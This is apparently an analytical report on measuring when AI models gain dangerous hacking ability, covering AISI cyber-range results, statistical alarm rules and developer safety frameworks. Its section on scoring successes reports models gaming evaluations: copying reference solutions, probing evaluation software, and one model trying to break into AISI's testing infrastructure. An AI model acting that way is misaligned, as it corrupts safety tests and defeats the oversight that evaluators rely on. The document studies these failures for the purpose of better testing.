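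A tester could not have told from the average number of steps how close Opus 4.6 was to finishing. If it had a 95.3% chance of completing each step, and one failure ended the run, it would average 16 steps and finish 22% of its runs. Ten runs in a row would still all fail about 9% of the time. If instead it always completed 16 steps and then met an obstacle it could not pass, it would also average 16 steps but never finish. If the danger level is a 1% success rate, onset came before Mythos Preview only in the first case. The date of the first recorded success is therefore only the latest possible date for onset.

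Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps is less informative than it looks, because most of the rise from Opus 4.6's 16 came from three successful runs. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed across all ten runs, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6. Leaving out a model's best runs always lowers its average, so this comparison understates Mythos Preview's improvement a little.

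Tests of single skills gave an earlier sign. Models began to solve AISI's expert-level exercises in April 2025, a year before any model finished The Last Ones. Scores on these exercises also rose more smoothly than completions did. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 52.4% of the exercises, Mythos Preview on 68.6% and GPT-5.5 on 71.4%. GPT-5.4 finished none of its ten runs of The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished three and GPT-5.5 finished two. The first completions came with a gain of 16 percentage points on the short exercises, but the 52% score alone gave no sign that completions were about to begin.

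The research group Epoch AI, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking ability, notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. Two developers reaching the same stage by May makes a general trend more likely than a breakthrough at one company, and scores from weaker models could reveal a general trend.

### A newer checkpoint of the same model

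AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete it. A later checkpoint of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

The first result gave little information about industrial systems because, as AISI pointed out, the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network. Testers could have learned whether the rest was hard for the model too by starting some runs from a prepared state just beyond those sections. If it wasn't, an improvement in IT skills alone would have been enough to turn repeated failure into regular success.

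The evidence that the checkpoints differ is stronger on Cooling Tower than on The Last Ones. On The Last Ones, two checkpoints with the same underlying success rate could easily get three and six successes in ten runs each. With uniform priors, the probability that the later checkpoint was better on that test is 90%. AISI concluded that notable jumps do not always require a new model release.

A test result applies to only one saved version of a model. If a developer tests a model in March and continues training it until May, the capability may appear in between, even though the model's name has not changed. A record that lists only model names would then misplace the onset. Testing the final saved version avoids this mistake but leaves less time to act on the result.

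### Zero Energy

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas. AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. The model was told only to gain administrator control of the research area.

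| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Eleven successes out of eleven mean that its success rate is above 76% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gives an upper bound after a string of failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

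GPT-5.6 Sol's zero success rate is harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but not how many attempts it made or how far they got, so readers can't put an upper bound on its success rate or tell whether it failed at the first obstacle or just short of the goal. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

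Several conditions made the range easier than a real company's network:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not represent public use.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- A built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. They still had no login details, but AISI treats them as having started with a foothold.

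The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but less to search through. Because of the configuration error, the test measured movement through a network better than it measured breaking in from outside. The error affects the comparison between models less, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed.

### Why one change of model looked both abrupt and gradual

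Irregular also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its tests included attacks on current, real software and hardware with no planted weakness. It sorted these attacks into four bands by predicted difficulty.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |
| Irregular: multistage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular: real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular: real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
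| Irregular: real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular: real systems, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Irregular: separate tasks, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: separate tasks, vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular: separate tasks, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Someone who saw only the top row would conclude that the ability had appeared without warning. The scenario scores suggest steady progress, while the Elite and evasion scores show none.

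Much of the difference comes from averaging. Zero Energy is a single task, so its score can go from nearly 0% to nearly 100% as soon as a model becomes good enough. A suite's tasks vary in difficulty, so the same improvement turns only some of them from failures into successes. Suppose ten scenarios are evenly spaced in difficulty, and a new model improves enough to master three more. The average rises by about 30 percentage points, close to the rise Irregular measured, but the success rate on the middle scenario of those three might go from 5% to 95%. As a small example from Irregular's results, GPT-6 Astra completed one scenario that no OpenAI model had previously solved.

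Long runs probably made the change on Zero Energy even sharper. The models could test one idea after another for hours, and a failed idea only used up tokens because nobody was watching. If a run allows 100 independent tries, a 0.1% chance of success per try gives a 10% chance of success in the run. A 5% chance per try gives 99%, so a moderately capable model can look almost perfectly reliable.

Zero Energy also had no alert defenders, so success there depended less on evading detection, the one skill at which Irregular found GPT-6 Astra no better than its predecessor. On the separate network and vulnerability tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were already so high that even a large improvement could add only a few points.

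The difficulty bands evidently don't fully match what these models find difficult, even though Irregular estimates difficulty before a run and adjusts it afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A tester therefore can't assume that models will succeed on Elite last, or that progress on Hard will predict when they first succeed on Elite. Irregular also doesn't report how many attempts the zero success rates on Elite are based on.

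The jump from 0% to 100% on Zero Energy in the table is striking partly because there were few runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol had twelve attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as 22%, while GPT-6 Astra's could have been as low as 76%. Going from 22% to 76% multiplies the odds of success by about 11, close to the factor of about 10 for the rise from 14% to 63% on the Easy challenges. The true change on Zero Energy was probably larger, since a factor of 11 requires both rates to be at the edge of what the data allow. But the two scores alone don't show how much larger.

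### How surprised were the testers?

After the Zero Energy results, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

AISI had been less surprised in April. Its report on Mythos Preview described a step up in a field already improving rapidly, and AISI predicted there that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. So AISI foresaw the need for a harder test but overestimated how long that test would last. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year. An unbiased forecaster should revise down about as often as up, so repeated upward revisions are evidence that the forecasts were too low.

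Outsiders can't tell from De Zoete's statement how wrong the expectation was, because "a lot longer" includes no date or probability. A forecast such as "a 10% chance that any model tested this year will solve the range in one of ten runs" would have let them judge how surprising the result was.

Other testers had mixed evidence. When Irregular assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities, and concluded that the newer model had crossed no new threshold. That conclusion was reasonable given past results, but it didn't indicate what the next model would do. GPT-5.6 Sol also succeeded in more than a quarter of its scenario attempts, which was a better warning because it showed that a model could already carry out some multistage attacks from start to finish.

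OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below "Critical". In August, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra about three months later, so defenders had some notice. But the notice came from testing a model that already existed, so it only gave them time to prepare for the release.

### What better tests would have shown

Zero Energy was a new range, so there was no record of earlier failures on it before the Astra models solved it. If a range takes five months to build, models also improve considerably in the meantime. By AISI's February estimate, the length of hacking task that models could handle more than doubled in that time.

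AISI built a series of harder ranges after April, and running the same models through all of them would help show where each begins to fail. Testers could get a finer scale from one network by switching its defences on one at a time. If GPT-5.6 Sol could break in with two defences on but not three, its zero on the full network would look much less reassuring. Such a scale would also let AISI quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, which it can't do now. According to Thesis9, AISI plans to start some runs on the next version from outside the network and others from a position already inside it. It could then measure skill at breaking in separately from skill at moving through the network.

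Older models are worth testing on a new range too. Scoring the milestones reached in thirty runs each by GPT-5.5, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.6 Sol would show whether models had been advancing towards the goal or had all stopped at the same obstacle. These runs can provide the missing results for earlier models within weeks of finishing the range.

Each run would need generous token and time limits. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, so a cap of 50 million would have cut short at least half of its successful runs. A 24-hour limit would have done the same to GPT-6 Astra. With both limits, AISI might have reported a partial success for each model and described the change as gradual.

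Once a model succeeds every time, cost can still show progress. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra have indistinguishable success rates on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long and cost about 40% as much. At the median costs, an attacker with $5,000 could pay for 11 successful runs with GPT-6 Astra and 29 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The limits of two cases in one field

The Last Ones and Zero Energy are well known because models succeeded on them. To judge how reliably a rising average of completed steps predicts full completion, a tester would also need cases in which the average rose and no completion followed. Without them, the tester can't calculate how often the signal would give a false alarm. Irregular's Elite band may be such a case, since scores rose in every band below it while the Elite score stayed at zero. But models could still succeed in the Elite band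 later, which would make the rising scores a correct warning.

The two cases aren't independent either. The same institute designed both ranges, and both tested long computer tasks during a few months of rapid progress in AI agents. The two cases can't show whether dangerous abilities usually appear in this way or whether 2026 was an unusual year for hacking. The cause of each jump is also unclear, because the compared models differed in many ways.

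Hacking is unusually easy to test this way. A computer can check whether the attack succeeded, testers can reset the network after every run, and even GPT-6 Astra's long runs cost only a few hundred dollars each. A test of whether a model can help someone produce a biological weapon has none of these advantages if it involves real laboratory work. Each attempt may take weeks, and testers can't safely finish the most dangerous tasks. They may have only a measure of partial progress, like the average number of steps completed, and no full successes to check it against.

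## Where should the alarm be set?

Whoever sets the alert level has to do so without knowing the model's true success rate, so the alarm will sometimes be wrong. How cautious the level should be depends on how much worse a late alarm is than a false one.

### Pricing the errors

Let q be the probability, given all the test results, that a model has reached the danger level. Staying silent costs q × C_late on average, where C_late is the extra harm from a late alarm. Raising the alarm costs (1 − q) × C_spurious on average. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

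$$q>\frac{C_{\text{spurious}}}{C_{\text{spurious}}+C_{\text{late}}}.$$

If a late alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, the developer should raise the alarm once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, even though the model is probably still harmless at that point.

Medical researchers use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it in that setting. The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how someone weighs the two kinds of error. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. This means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility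 of diagnostic tests* notes that a threshold of 5% implies a ratio of 19. Any alert level implies such a ratio, even if nobody wrote one down. For example, a policy of waiting until the probability of danger exceeds 50% implies that a late alarm is no worse than a false one.

### How many successes should count?

Suppose the danger level is a 5% success rate and a tester makes 60 runs. One success would be enough to raise the alarm if models without the capability never succeeded. But a run can succeed spuriously because the solution leaked, the grader made an error or the test environment had a flaw. Say this happens in 1% of runs by a model without the capability.

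| Alarm rule for 60 runs | Chance of a spurious alarm | Chance of catching a 5% model |
|---|---|---|
| Any success | 45% | 95% |
| At least two successes | 12% | 81% |
| At least three successes | 2% | 58% |
| Any success that survives inspection | 6% | 95% |

The last row assumes that an inspector recognises nine out of ten spurious successes and wrongly rejects one genuine success in twenty.

To choose between the first two rules, the tester needs to know how bad a late alarm is compared with a false one, and how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test. If that prior probability was 10%, exactly one success lowers it to 4.6%, because a 1% spurious success rate would produce about one success in 60 runs. The result is just under the 4.8% threshold for raising an alarm when a late alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one. Two successes raise the probability to 20%, which justifies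 an alarm. If the prior was 20%, one success lowers it to 10%, and the developer should still raise the alarm.

### Inspecting the successes

Inspection works better than either counting rule because an inspector can see how the model succeeded. Requiring a second success rejects genuine and spurious single successes alike. Inspection also takes little work, since a harmless model produces an average of 0.6 successes in 60 runs and a model at the danger level produces three. An inspector who recognises about four in five spurious successes would match the 12% spurious-alarm rate of the two-success rule while catching far more dangerous models.

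A counting rule also needs a stable spurious rate, but there is good evidence that it varies between models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks, mostly of software work. On SWE-Bench Pro, they took the tasks that all the compared models had passed and measured the share on which each model had deliberately exploited a flaw. The share was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Models often exploited a flaw by looking up the reference solution in the project's recorded history. If the spurious rate in the 60-run example rose from 1% to 3% of runs, the two-success rule would give a spurious alarm 54% of the time instead of 12%.

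Hacking tests have the same problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%. AISI believes undetected cheating did not inflate its published results, because it reads transcripts by hand before publishing. Asking models about their cheating can't replace reading the transcripts, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

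Whether a model sets off the alarm can depend on how testers score runs in which it cheats. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it estimated a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. An alarm set at 40 hours would have gone off unless cheating runs counted as failures. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

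A run in which the model cheated counts as neither a success nor a clean failure for the alarm, since nobody knows whether the model could have finished honestly. The best response is to repair the test and run it again. Luo and colleagues found that blocking the recorded exploit was not enough, because a model could reach the same protected information by another route. They accepted a repaired task only after new attempts showed that the leak was closed and that the task could still be solved legitimately.

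Some cheating is itself evidence of danger. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Such runs need a separate category, because an inspector who only checked whether the model had solved the task as intended would record a failure and miss a real attempt at hacking.

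Inspectors also disagree. In Luo and colleagues' study, two team members independently judged whether 39 successful runs were legitimate, and they agreed on 34. In the other five, the same person was stricter. If one inspector can dismiss a success, a strict inspector will make the alarm late more often. A safer rule is to treat a disputed success as genuine until a repeat test settles it.

Inspecting only the successes also biases the score downward, because every mistake it uncovers lowers the score. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 hacking runs by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. A tester who never reads failed runs will count these spurious failures as evidence of safety.

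### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Sixty runs may be more than a tester needs. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that involves checking the evidence after every run and stopping once that evidence is strong enough. The test compares two success rates, here 0.5% for a harmless model and 5% for a dangerous one. The 0.5% allows for spurious successes that inspection misses.

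The tester starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and updates it after each attempt. A success is ten times as likely at a success rate of 5% as at 0.5%, so each success multiplies the ratio by 10. Each failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.995, or about 0.955. With error rates of 5% in both directions, the tester judges the model dangerous if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and not dangerous if it falls to 1/19.

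One success can't raise the ratio to 19, but two early ones raise it to nearly 100, which is enough to trigger the alarm. The second success must come within the first 37 runs; otherwise the tester needs a third. The ratio falls below 1/19 after 64 failures with no successes, or after 114 failures if there has been one success.

Because the ratio usually overshoots 19, the actual chance of a false alarm is about 2%, while the chance of missing a model that succeeds 5% of the time stays at about 5%. The test takes about 80 runs on average if the true rate is 0.5% and about 50 if it is 5%. A fixed plan with similar error rates needs 124 runs, with the alarm set at three successes. The savings shrink when the true rate lies between the two chosen ones. Near 2%, the test takes longer and is nearly as likely to reach one verdict as the other. The test also takes many more runs when the danger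 level is low. For example, a tester choosing between 0.1% and 1% needs 326 straight failures to settle on 0.1%.

A tester can't get the same benefit by checking an ordinary counting rule as often as they like. A tester who makes 60 more runs whenever the first 60 produce no success raises the any-success rule's chance of a false alarm from 45% to 70%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make AI evaluation cheaper, also stresses that early stopping is reliable only with a valid sequential rule.

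A statistical test is "anytime-valid" if the limit on its error rate holds however long testing continues. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) builds one for deciding when a language model has generated enough candidate answers. The test works like a series of bets against a hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or worse if the hypothesis were true. Wald's ratio can be used the same way here. If a model's true success rate is 0.5% or less, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A developer could therefore keep testing a released model for as long as it is in use, and raise the alarm if the ratio reached 20.

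*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool published by AISI for ending a series of runs early. The tool stops when the estimate of the success rate is precise enough, and in nine trial settings it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, so if the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool treats the uncertainty interval as five times its actual width. With a uniform prior and the tool's usual precision target, this would raise the number of straight failures required before stopping from about 80 to about 420. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, and Pilditch tested it separately. Wald's test suits an alarm better, because a developer doesn't need to know whether a model's success rate is 30% or 35% if the danger level is 5%.

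### Leaving room for growth

A model just below the danger level today may have a successor above it before the next round of tests. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months and tests come every m months, the alert level should be

$$\text{danger level}\times 2^{-m/d}.$$

AISI's two estimates of d for hacking are 8 months and 4.7 months. With tests every six months, the alarm should be set at 59% of the danger level under the first estimate and 41% under the second. If the dangerous attack would take an expert 20 hours, the alarm should go off when models can carry out similar attacks that would take an expert about 12 hours in the first case and 8 hours in the second.

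A developer also needs time to act. If new safeguards take three months to build, m should be nine months instead of six, which lowers the alert levels to 46% and 27%. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives weak elicitation as another reason for a safety buffer. If better tools could let a model complete tasks that are 50% longer, the 41% falls to 28%.

The formula is sensitive to d, and recent models have beaten both of AISI's trends. If a developer assumes that d is 8 months when it is actually 4.7, a model just under the 59% alert level could be followed three and a half months later by one at the danger level, two and a half months before the next test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a related weakness, which is waiting to test until someone notices a jump in capability. By then, the jump may be too large for the safeguards. A fixed, frequent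 schedule avoids this and allows a smaller margin.

Stating the margin as an end-to-end success rate is nearly useless when the score is zero. For a task with ten equally hard steps, a danger level of 1% and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the success rate six months before onset would be 0.42% if the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. If the chance of a fatal error is instead constant per unit of work, the rate would be about one in 70,000. A tester who made 300 runs would see no success 29% of the time in the first case and 99.6% of the time in the second. A tester who sees none can't tell whether the model has reached the alert level, and isn't sure what that level should be.

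The margin has to rest on something that models can already do some of the time:

- **Step rates.** In the constant-error case, the success rate on each step would be 33% six months before onset and 63% at onset. Fifty runs per step can easily tell those apart. If one step is much harder than the rest, the alert level should apply to that step, since the average would hide it.
- **Milestones.** The alarm can go off when any run gets past a checkpoint that has always stopped earlier models.
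- **Easier tasks.** The tester can apply the formula directly to shorter versions of the same attack, and raise the alarm when models reach the danger level's success rate on those.
- **Aided runs.** If a model finishes the attack once someone supplies the hardest step, it may be only one skill away from finishing alone.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, mentions in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that some developers are exploring partial credit and graded difficulty for this purpose. None of these signals has a known lead time, but a tester can estimate one from older capabilities by measuring how many months passed between the first aided success and the first unaided one. A margin based on that estimate is reliable only to the extent that the new capability resembles the older ones.

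### What happens above the hardest test

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) offers a mathematical model of how well a collection of tests tracks rising danger. It places danger on a single scale, for example from 0 to 10, and estimates a model's danger as the highest level that any test has revealed. Tests never give a spurious success in this model, so the estimate can only be too low. Testers may cover some parts of the scale better than others, and r(u) measures how sensitive the tests are at level u. If the true danger is y, the probability of having detected that it passed the danger threshold y\* is

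$$1-\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The paper sets the threshold at 5 and assumes danger rises by one unit per time step. When tests are equally good at every danger level up to 10, weak tests miss the threshold crossing less than 10% of the time. They detect it 1.5 steps late on average, compared with 0.5 steps for tests four times as sensitive.

The results are much worse if the tests thin out above level 6, as they might when nobody has had the money or time to build harder ones. The weak tests miss the crossing 40% of the time and the strong ones about 10%. If the threshold lies in the thinly tested region, both miss it more than 80% of the time. By the paper's formulas, the strong tests also underestimate the danger by about 0.5 when it is at level 6, and by 3.6 when it reaches 10. AISI's older hacking suite has a similar problem, because Mythos Preview already succeeds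 every time on its longest tasks.

The opposite allocation, with most of the tests above level 6, usually still detects the crossing, but about one step later, and it gives testers little idea of the trend before the threshold. The paper therefore recommends dividing the budget between tests near the estimated current level and harder ones. Tests just above the threshold seem particularly valuable because they can detect every later model, whereas a test at level 9 can detect only models that have reached that level. Starting late also leaves testers less time to prepare the same tests and less of a trend to show where to place them.

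The model also supports setting the alert level below the danger level. With weak tests that thin out above 6, lowering the alert level from 5 to 4 cuts the chance of missing the crossing from 41% to 25%. But the model can't be used to decide how low to go, because it leaves out false alarms and so has no penalty for setting the level too low. Nobody can yet fill in real values of r(u) either, which the paper acknowledges are hard to infer from actual evaluations. The model is more useful as a warning against an uneven set of tests than as a way to calculate an alert level.

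### Many tests, then a closer look

Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) calculates that ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For large numbers of tests, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a less strict correction that limits the share of positive results that are false.

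Both corrections make spurious alarms less likely but late alarms more likely. With ten hacking tasks, 60 runs on each and a 1% spurious rate, the two-success rule gives a spurious alarm on at least one task 73% of the time. To bring that below 5%, the rule must require four successes on a single task. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on just one of the ten tasks would then trigger an alarm on that task only 35% of the time, instead of 81%. If a late alarm does 20 times as much harm as a spurious one, the four-success rule is worse than the two-success rule.

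It is better to keep the first test sensitive and follow any positive result with a second, more specific test. Suppose the first test is 60 runs, with an alarm at any success, and the second consists of inspection, repairs and fresh runs with expert supervision. If the second test confirms 95% of the dangerous models that reach it and 5% of the harmless ones, the two tests together catch 91% of dangerous models and give a false alarm for 2% of harmless ones. When one model in ten is dangerous, about half of all models need the second test. If that test costs ten times as much as the first, the two-test approach costs about 60% as much as giving every model the second test.

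The first stage limits what the whole procedure can catch, because a model it misses never reaches the second. The calculation also assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes. If both use the same weak scaffold, the second stage would probably miss the same models as the first, so it adds less than calculated.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence in industry. Developers first compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks, which takes days. If the model might be close to a threshold, they test the specific skills that experts think are holding attackers back, which can take up to a couple of weeks. The most realistic stage simulates large parts of an attack and is too expensive to repeat for every model. The Forum notes that developers may deliberately send more models than necessary to the later stages, since missing a harmful capability is worse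 than running an unnecessary test. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for developers behind the frontier, also starts with low-cost tests and requires thorough ones once a model's general capability passes a threshold.

General benchmarks are a risky first stage for specialised models. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a model trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field despite scoring poorly overall. The first stage for such models should include at least a few tests of the dangerous skill itself.

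Testers should choose the alert level and scoring rules before they see any results. Otherwise they can find a reason to exclude an unwelcome success, or keep adding runs until the success rate falls below the alert level. The Frontier Model Forum objects that testers often discover a test's flaws only while running it, so a fixed plan can hinder them. A developer can allow for that by publishing any change together with the result under the original rule.

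### Ignored alarms, late alarms and guessed costs

One objection to a sensitive alarm is that people learn to ignore it. If one model in ten is dangerous, 81% of the alarms under the any-success rule are false. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* lists motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing. Staff facing a deadline dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then try to justify the dismissal. If they ignored half of all alarms, the any-success rule would catch 48% of dangerous models, fewer than the two-success rule would catch if people always acted on it.

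This objection is strong against an alarm that stops a release every time, but much weaker against one that prompts a closer look. With inspection, 64% of alarms would be correct. The first response can also be mild. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that several developers use tiers of thresholds, with safeguards that begin well before the intolerable level. A developer could delay wider access for two weeks at the first tier and save a full stop for a confirmed result. A false alarm then does less harm, which by the cost rule justifies setting the alarm even earlier.

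A late alarm can still be useful after a model is released, though others disagree, unless the developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them. The developer can still restrict access, and defenders have some time before anyone can download an equally capable model. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for hacking at the time of testing, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months. An alarm three months late would leave defenders one to four months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so a late alarm now leaves less time. A more realistic C\_late would grow with each month of delay, instead of being the same for an alarm that comes a month late and one that never comes.

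The cost ratio and the prior are also guesses. *Decision curve analysis revisited* accepts that the ratio is subjective even in medicine, where it varies between doctors and between patients. The usual response is to repeat the calculation over a range of ratios and see whether the decision changes. The table does this for the 60-run example, with a 10% prior. Costs are averages per model tested, in units of one false alarm, and exclude the cost of testing.

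| Rule | Late alarm 5 times as costly | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| At least two successes | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.02 |
| Any success that survives inspection | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Alarm for every model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Whether to set the alarm at one raw success or two depends heavily on the ratio, and at a ratio of 20 the choice hardly matters. Inspection has the lowest loss in all three columns, so people who disagree about the ratio by a factor of 20 can still agree to inspect. At a ratio of 100, the any-success rule is barely better than treating every model as dangerous without testing it.

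## What do current policies and laws do when earlier models scored zero?

If a model fails all thirty runs of a network intrusion, its success rate is probably below 9.5%. Neither the leading scaling policies nor the EU's code for AI developers specifies whether that is low enough, so the developer must judge how far a model with no successes is from the capability described in the policy or code.

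Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, five months after Anthropic completely rewrote the policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has been in its second version since April 2025. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI still used the existing criteria when it rated GPT-6 Astra in September. Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers Google DeepMind's models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU Code of Practice, a set of commitments, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

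| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a test? | A model significantly more capable or risky than those already analysed | A new frontier model, or a change that significantly raises capability | Regular checks of the strongest models | A planned release, plus lighter tests at points the developer sets |
| How often? | A risk report every 3–6 months | No fixed interval | No fixed interval | Updates at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
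| How much elicitation? | "Significant effort", with no set standard | What the attacker in question could draw out, with few refusals and the best available scaffolds | Suitable scaffolds and other aids | At least what a realistic attacker could manage |
| What counts as crossing? | A judgement against a written description | The same, with indicative scores on some automated tests | The same, with an alert threshold below it | Measurable risk tiers that the developer defines |
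| What margin? | None fixed | None fixed, though "High" comes before "Critical" | The gap between alert threshold and critical level | An "appropriate" margin, with no figure |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Company governance bodies | The developer, under the EU AI Office's supervision |

OpenAI's elicitation standard is the most useful of the four against misleading scores of zero, because it rules out two common causes, refusals and a poor scaffold. Anthropic once had more specific rules but didn't always meet them. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step.

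Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, which Anthropic covers in a separate compliance document. The policy's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current policy promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

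The law mostly enforces whatever developers have written in their own safety frameworks. Signatories of the EU Code must give their frameworks to the AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs and, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as one. ACommitment such as "we will act at a 1% success rate" is much easier to violate than "we may consider acting", so the fines may discourage the precise commitments that would make it possible to check whether an alarm had been triggered.

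### Google's alert thresholds

Google's framework has the clearest written margin, because it sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to check whether a model has reached the threshold, and may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. This follows the same reasoning as the safety-margin formula but doesn't include numbers.

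In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. Google thought that revisions over the following months might reach the critical level, so it accelerated its work on safeguards and released the model. A low alert threshold is practical when the first response to crossing it is this mild.

The threshold is hard to place. The 2025 version of the framework defined the critical level for hacking as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". For tests every six months under AISI's faster trend, the margin formula gives a threshold of 41% of the critical level, but nobody can calculate 41% of that description. Google first has to translate it into particular tasks, and if every model scores zero on those, it needs an alert threshold on easier ones.

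### Retesting after a set increase in compute

Developers used to tie their tests to increases in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. A model has four times the effective compute of an earlier one if matching it with the earlier model's methods would take four times the computing power used to train the earlier model. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test after every doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic after every fourfold increase or every three months. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase or every three months of finetuning progress.

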